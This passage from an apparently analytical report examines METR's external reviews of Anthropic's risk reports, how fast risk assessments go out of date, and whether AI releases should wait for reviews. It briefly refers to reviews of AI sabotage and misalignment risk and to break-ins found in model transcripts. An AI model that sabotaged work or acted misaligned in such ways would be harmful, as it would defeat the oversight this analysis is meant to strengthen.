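Hiring more people would help only if they were qualified, and few people outside the AI companies have used internal access to assess the risk of an advanced AI model. METR carried out the five reviews in the table and the four-company assessment, and supplies the embedded team. Any blind spot at METR could affect all of this work. Anthropic could reduce this danger by giving a second organisation the same access for at least one review, even if that meant METR did fewer.

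### What the reviews have changed

There is no public sign that any of the five reviews changed a rating or stopped a release. METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the overall risk was low or very low, so it had no reason to ask for a different rating or a halt to the release. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, but it cited cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

METR's reviews have changed the documents more than the decisions. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct what it had written about training, and in 2026 they led it to revise its argument about sabotage. METR made further criticisms in May, and the contents list of Anthropic's August report included an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D", though the company may have had other reasons for that change.

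Preparing for the review also exposed a mistake before METR had read the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's earlier search found three break-ins to real systems but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The company then ran its search of 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

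The November review could have a larger effect, because METR thinks Anthropic's AI models may have crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, saying that Anthropic appears to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

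METR can't make Anthropic accept its finding that the company has crossed a threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. If Anthropic agrees with METR, an outside review will have helped to change how the company classifies its AI models. Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence, so if it disagrees, readers will have to choose between two interpretations of material they mostly can't see.

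## How long a risk model stays valid

METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic covered the AI models that the company had on 15 July. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. A risk model describes a system as it was on a particular date, and it becomes less reliable as the system, its users and its safeguards change. Nuclear engineers' risk models also go out of date, but more slowly.

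### Maintenance and upgrades

Nuclear plant owners keep their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) up to date through configuration control. Staff watch for anything that could make the PRA wrong, such as new equipment, a rewritten emergency procedure or another year of failure records. They decide whether each change affects the PRA, and record which version of the PRA and its software produced each result. They revise the PRA only now and then, so some changes are always waiting to be included, and staff have to consider their combined effect before using the PRA for a decision. For example, ten changes that each raise the core damage frequency by 2% together raise it by about 22%.

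The NRC divides PRA revisions into maintenance and upgrades. In maintenance, analysts add new facts to a PRA whose methods reviewers have already checked. If another year of records shows that a pump fails 3 times per 1,000 starts instead of 2, the analysts change the number without a new peer review. An upgrade goes beyond what reviewers have checked, for example by adding a first earthquake model, using a method that is new to that PRA, or applying a familiar method in a different context. Other experts then have to review the new part, even if it barely changes the total risk estimate. Adopting a newly developed method is also an upgrade, even if experts have already approved the method itself.

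The NRC has required plants licensed under its combined procedure to upgrade their risk models at least every four years. That would be far too slow for AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about AI that helps build its own successors, Rodriguez recalls that Anthropic's Claude couldn't look at a photo in late 2023. By late 2025, the company said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours.

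### Changes without a new design

A developer or its customers can also change the risk without building a new AI model. The table applies six such changes to the worked example of criminals who break into company networks.

| Change | Invented example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the AI model to write better code | Success rates, and every test result from before the training |
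| New tools or prompts | The AI model gets a web browser | Success rates, and the list of scenarios |
| Wider access | A product for 1,000 vetted customers opens to the public | The number of criminal groups |
| Longer tasks | The AI model works alone for days instead of minutes | Attempts per group, and the chance that someone notices in time |
| Altered safeguards | A setting switches off a filter | Every estimate that assumes the filter works |
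| New uses | Criminals find that a translation tool writes good extortion letters | The list of scenarios, and the damage per success |

Some of these changes are maintenance because they need only a new number. If wider access raises the number of groups, for example, anyone can update that figure and recalculate the damage. But if the browser lets the AI model attack websites directly, the developer needs a new scenario that no expert has estimated and no reviewer has seen. Adding it would be an upgrade by the NRC's test.

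Small changes also combine, as they do in a power plant. If further training doubles the success rate and wider access doubles the number of groups, the damage rises from $400 million to $1.6 billion. A developer that reassesses only when a single change more than doubles the risk would miss the fourfold increase.

An expiry date does not protect against a change that nobody knows about. Anthropic's February 2026 rating for biological weapons was out of date on the day it was published because of a gap in contractors' filters, which The Next Web reported.

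### From coverage date to review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a coverage date, which is the date up to which a risk report describes the developer's systems and safeguards. For the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that it had focused largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when it finished the main draft. The table compares such dates with the publication dates of METR's reviews.

| Subject of the review | Evidence up to | Report dated | Review published | Age of the evidence by then |
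|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025, mostly | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 at the latest | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | At least 29 days |
| Automated research, February report | February 2026 at the latest | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 days |
| Misalignment, August report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
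| Automated research, August report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

Anthropic published the August report 30 days after its coverage date, which Mowshowitz considers a long time at the current pace. The two reviews came out 67 and 83 days after that. Part of the delay produced better evidence, since METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data for the slower review.

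Anthropic announced newer AI models before assessments of its earlier ones were published. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a month before it published the pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) limited its May verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable AI models, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April. Readers in May therefore had no outside opinion on the risk from automated research for Mythos Preview.

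The gap was wider in November. Anthropic had released Opus 5 after the August report's coverage date but before the report came out, and Opus 5.5 in September. The Indian Express reports that it also finished training two internal AI models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. Employees who used the most capable internal AI model reported productivity gains about twice those they had earlier reported with Mythos 5. METR's "low" rating covered none of these AI models, but METR published a separate assessment the same day of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October, so readers could see that the situation had changed.

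A fixed number of days also covers more change when progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If so, they improved as much in those 113 days as they once did in about seven months.

### Ways to make an assessment last

According to METR, Anthropic argued that the assessment in its pilot report would also apply to future AI models within a specified "scope of applicability". A clause like this saves a developer from writing a new report for every small revision, and readers can see in advance when the old one will stop applying. But small increases in capability can add up. If the clause covers any AI model that scores up to 20% higher than the one before it on some scale, then after five releases that each score 20% higher, the newest scores about 2.5 times as high as the assessed model. The developer should therefore measure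 increases from the last AI model that had a full assessment.

Triggers for reassessment are more common. In METR's example framework for developers, the company runs lighter tests each time an AI model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) doubles. It also runs them after each later training phase and before giving the AI model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. It runs a full assessment before a public release, after any material change, and at least every six months for the most capable AI models on the market. The company can skip the six-month assessment if nothing has changed, if the AI model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model will go on sale within a month.

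METR's framework leaves a blank for the company to justify its choice of triggers. That choice is hard to justify because the company would need evidence that no dangerous ability will appear within a single doubling.

Triggers based on test scores stop working once AI models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). METR's researchers have the same problem with publicly available AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If one AI model solves 39 of 40 tasks and its successor solves all 40, the developer can't tell whether the successor is slightly better or ten times better. It then has to build harder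 tests or rely on its staff's opinions.

Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of its own progress, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company reaches it when its AI models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold lies inside METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

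The estimate also changed over time. Mowshowitz reports that it was at least 1.5 in Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 and 1.9 about six weeks later, once METR had included the latest internal AI models. A developer could address both problems by acting when the top of the range reaches the threshold, though it would then sometimes act too early.

A safety margin for expected progress is another way to buy time. If the risk doubles every *d* months, an estimate *E* stays below a limit *L* for *T* months:

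T = d × log₂(L / E)

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $800 million a year for the break-ins, and the developer estimates $400 million. If the risk doubles every six months, the estimate stays valid for six months from the coverage date. If the risk doubles every three months, the estimate is valid for only three, and a review as slow as METR's November review would appear too late. At that rate, the initial estimate would have to be about $170 million or less to stay valid through the review and another three months of use.

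With this margin, a developer would hold back some AI models that would have been safe on release. The margin also depends on a forecast of *d*, and good forecasters have been wrong about the pace. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Touzet and colleagues want risk modelling to be "dynamic and iterative", with developers adding test results, incidents and red-team findings as they come in. A dynamic safety case applies this idea to a written safety argument. Where it can, the developer attaches a measurement to each claim, such as the share of forbidden requests a filter blocks, and software alerts the developer when the measurement leaves the range the claim depends on.

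This automates maintenance but does little for upgrades, because an alert can't be triggered by a scenario nobody has written down. Reviewers also need a fixed version, since they can't approve an argument that changes every day, and later readers need a list of what has changed since that version.

A short update between full reports takes less work than another full report. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they published one in October 2025, nine months after the first International AI Safety Report. In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists, rose from about 5% to about 25%. An update should also state whether the original conclusions still hold, so that readers don't have to work that out themselves.

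Finally, a developer can assess the whole company instead of each AI model separately. Anthropic's risk reports do this and come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's four-company assessment also looked at all the AI agents inside each company. Such a report can include AI models that never go on sale, and risks that add up across several models. But it is still a snapshot. METR's assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and the report came out 64 days later, on 19 May. Unless the company also ties its reports to releases, it can release a much more capable AI model the day after publishing a report, and no report will cover that model for months.

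### Should releases wait for reviews?

Some people think reviews should fit the release schedule. A late review can't affect a decision the company has already made, and METR needed only about three weeks to find significant problems in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Waiting for reviews also gives an advantage to companies that skip them. Karnofsky's preference for rough versions and frequent revision also supports this view.

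Their best argument is that public release may no longer be the moment that matters most for risk. Anthropic's unreleased AI models have sped up its research. A rule that delayed only public releases would not have reduced the risk from this internal use, and would have made outsiders wait longer to test the models.

The best counterargument is that reviews made to fit the development schedule will get shorter as development speeds up. Rodriguez warns that each faster round of development leaves less time to check that a new AI model is safe before it helps to build the next one. If new AI models arrive 16 weeks apart at first, and each gap is 20% shorter than the last, an 11-week review fits into the first two gaps, of 16 and about 13 weeks. The third gap is only about 10 weeks, so reviewers would have to do less even though the AI models had become more capable.

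Companies have shown that they can delay a release or a training run, at least briefly. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold. The Office of Rep. Casar cited that hold in a letter asking whether Anthropic would hold comparable runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing its security incidents.

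But a general rule would cause more difficulty than a few exceptions. There are very few qualified reviewers, so one slow review could hold up a whole company, and a company losing money every week would press for a quick verdict. Embedded reviewers might ease these problems, since they wouldn't have to learn how the company works each time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that companies still decide whether to grant such access.

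The NRC's distinction between maintenance and upgrades could determine which releases need a new review. If a developer retrains an AI model slightly and its scores stay within the range that reviewers have already considered, the developer could release the new version on schedule and record the change. If the AI model saturates the tests, gains a tool that no scenario covers, or starts to run the company's research, the developer would wait for a review before releasing it or using it internally. Most releases would then lose little time. Someone independent would have to classify each change, because a developer could save months by calling an upgrade maintenance.
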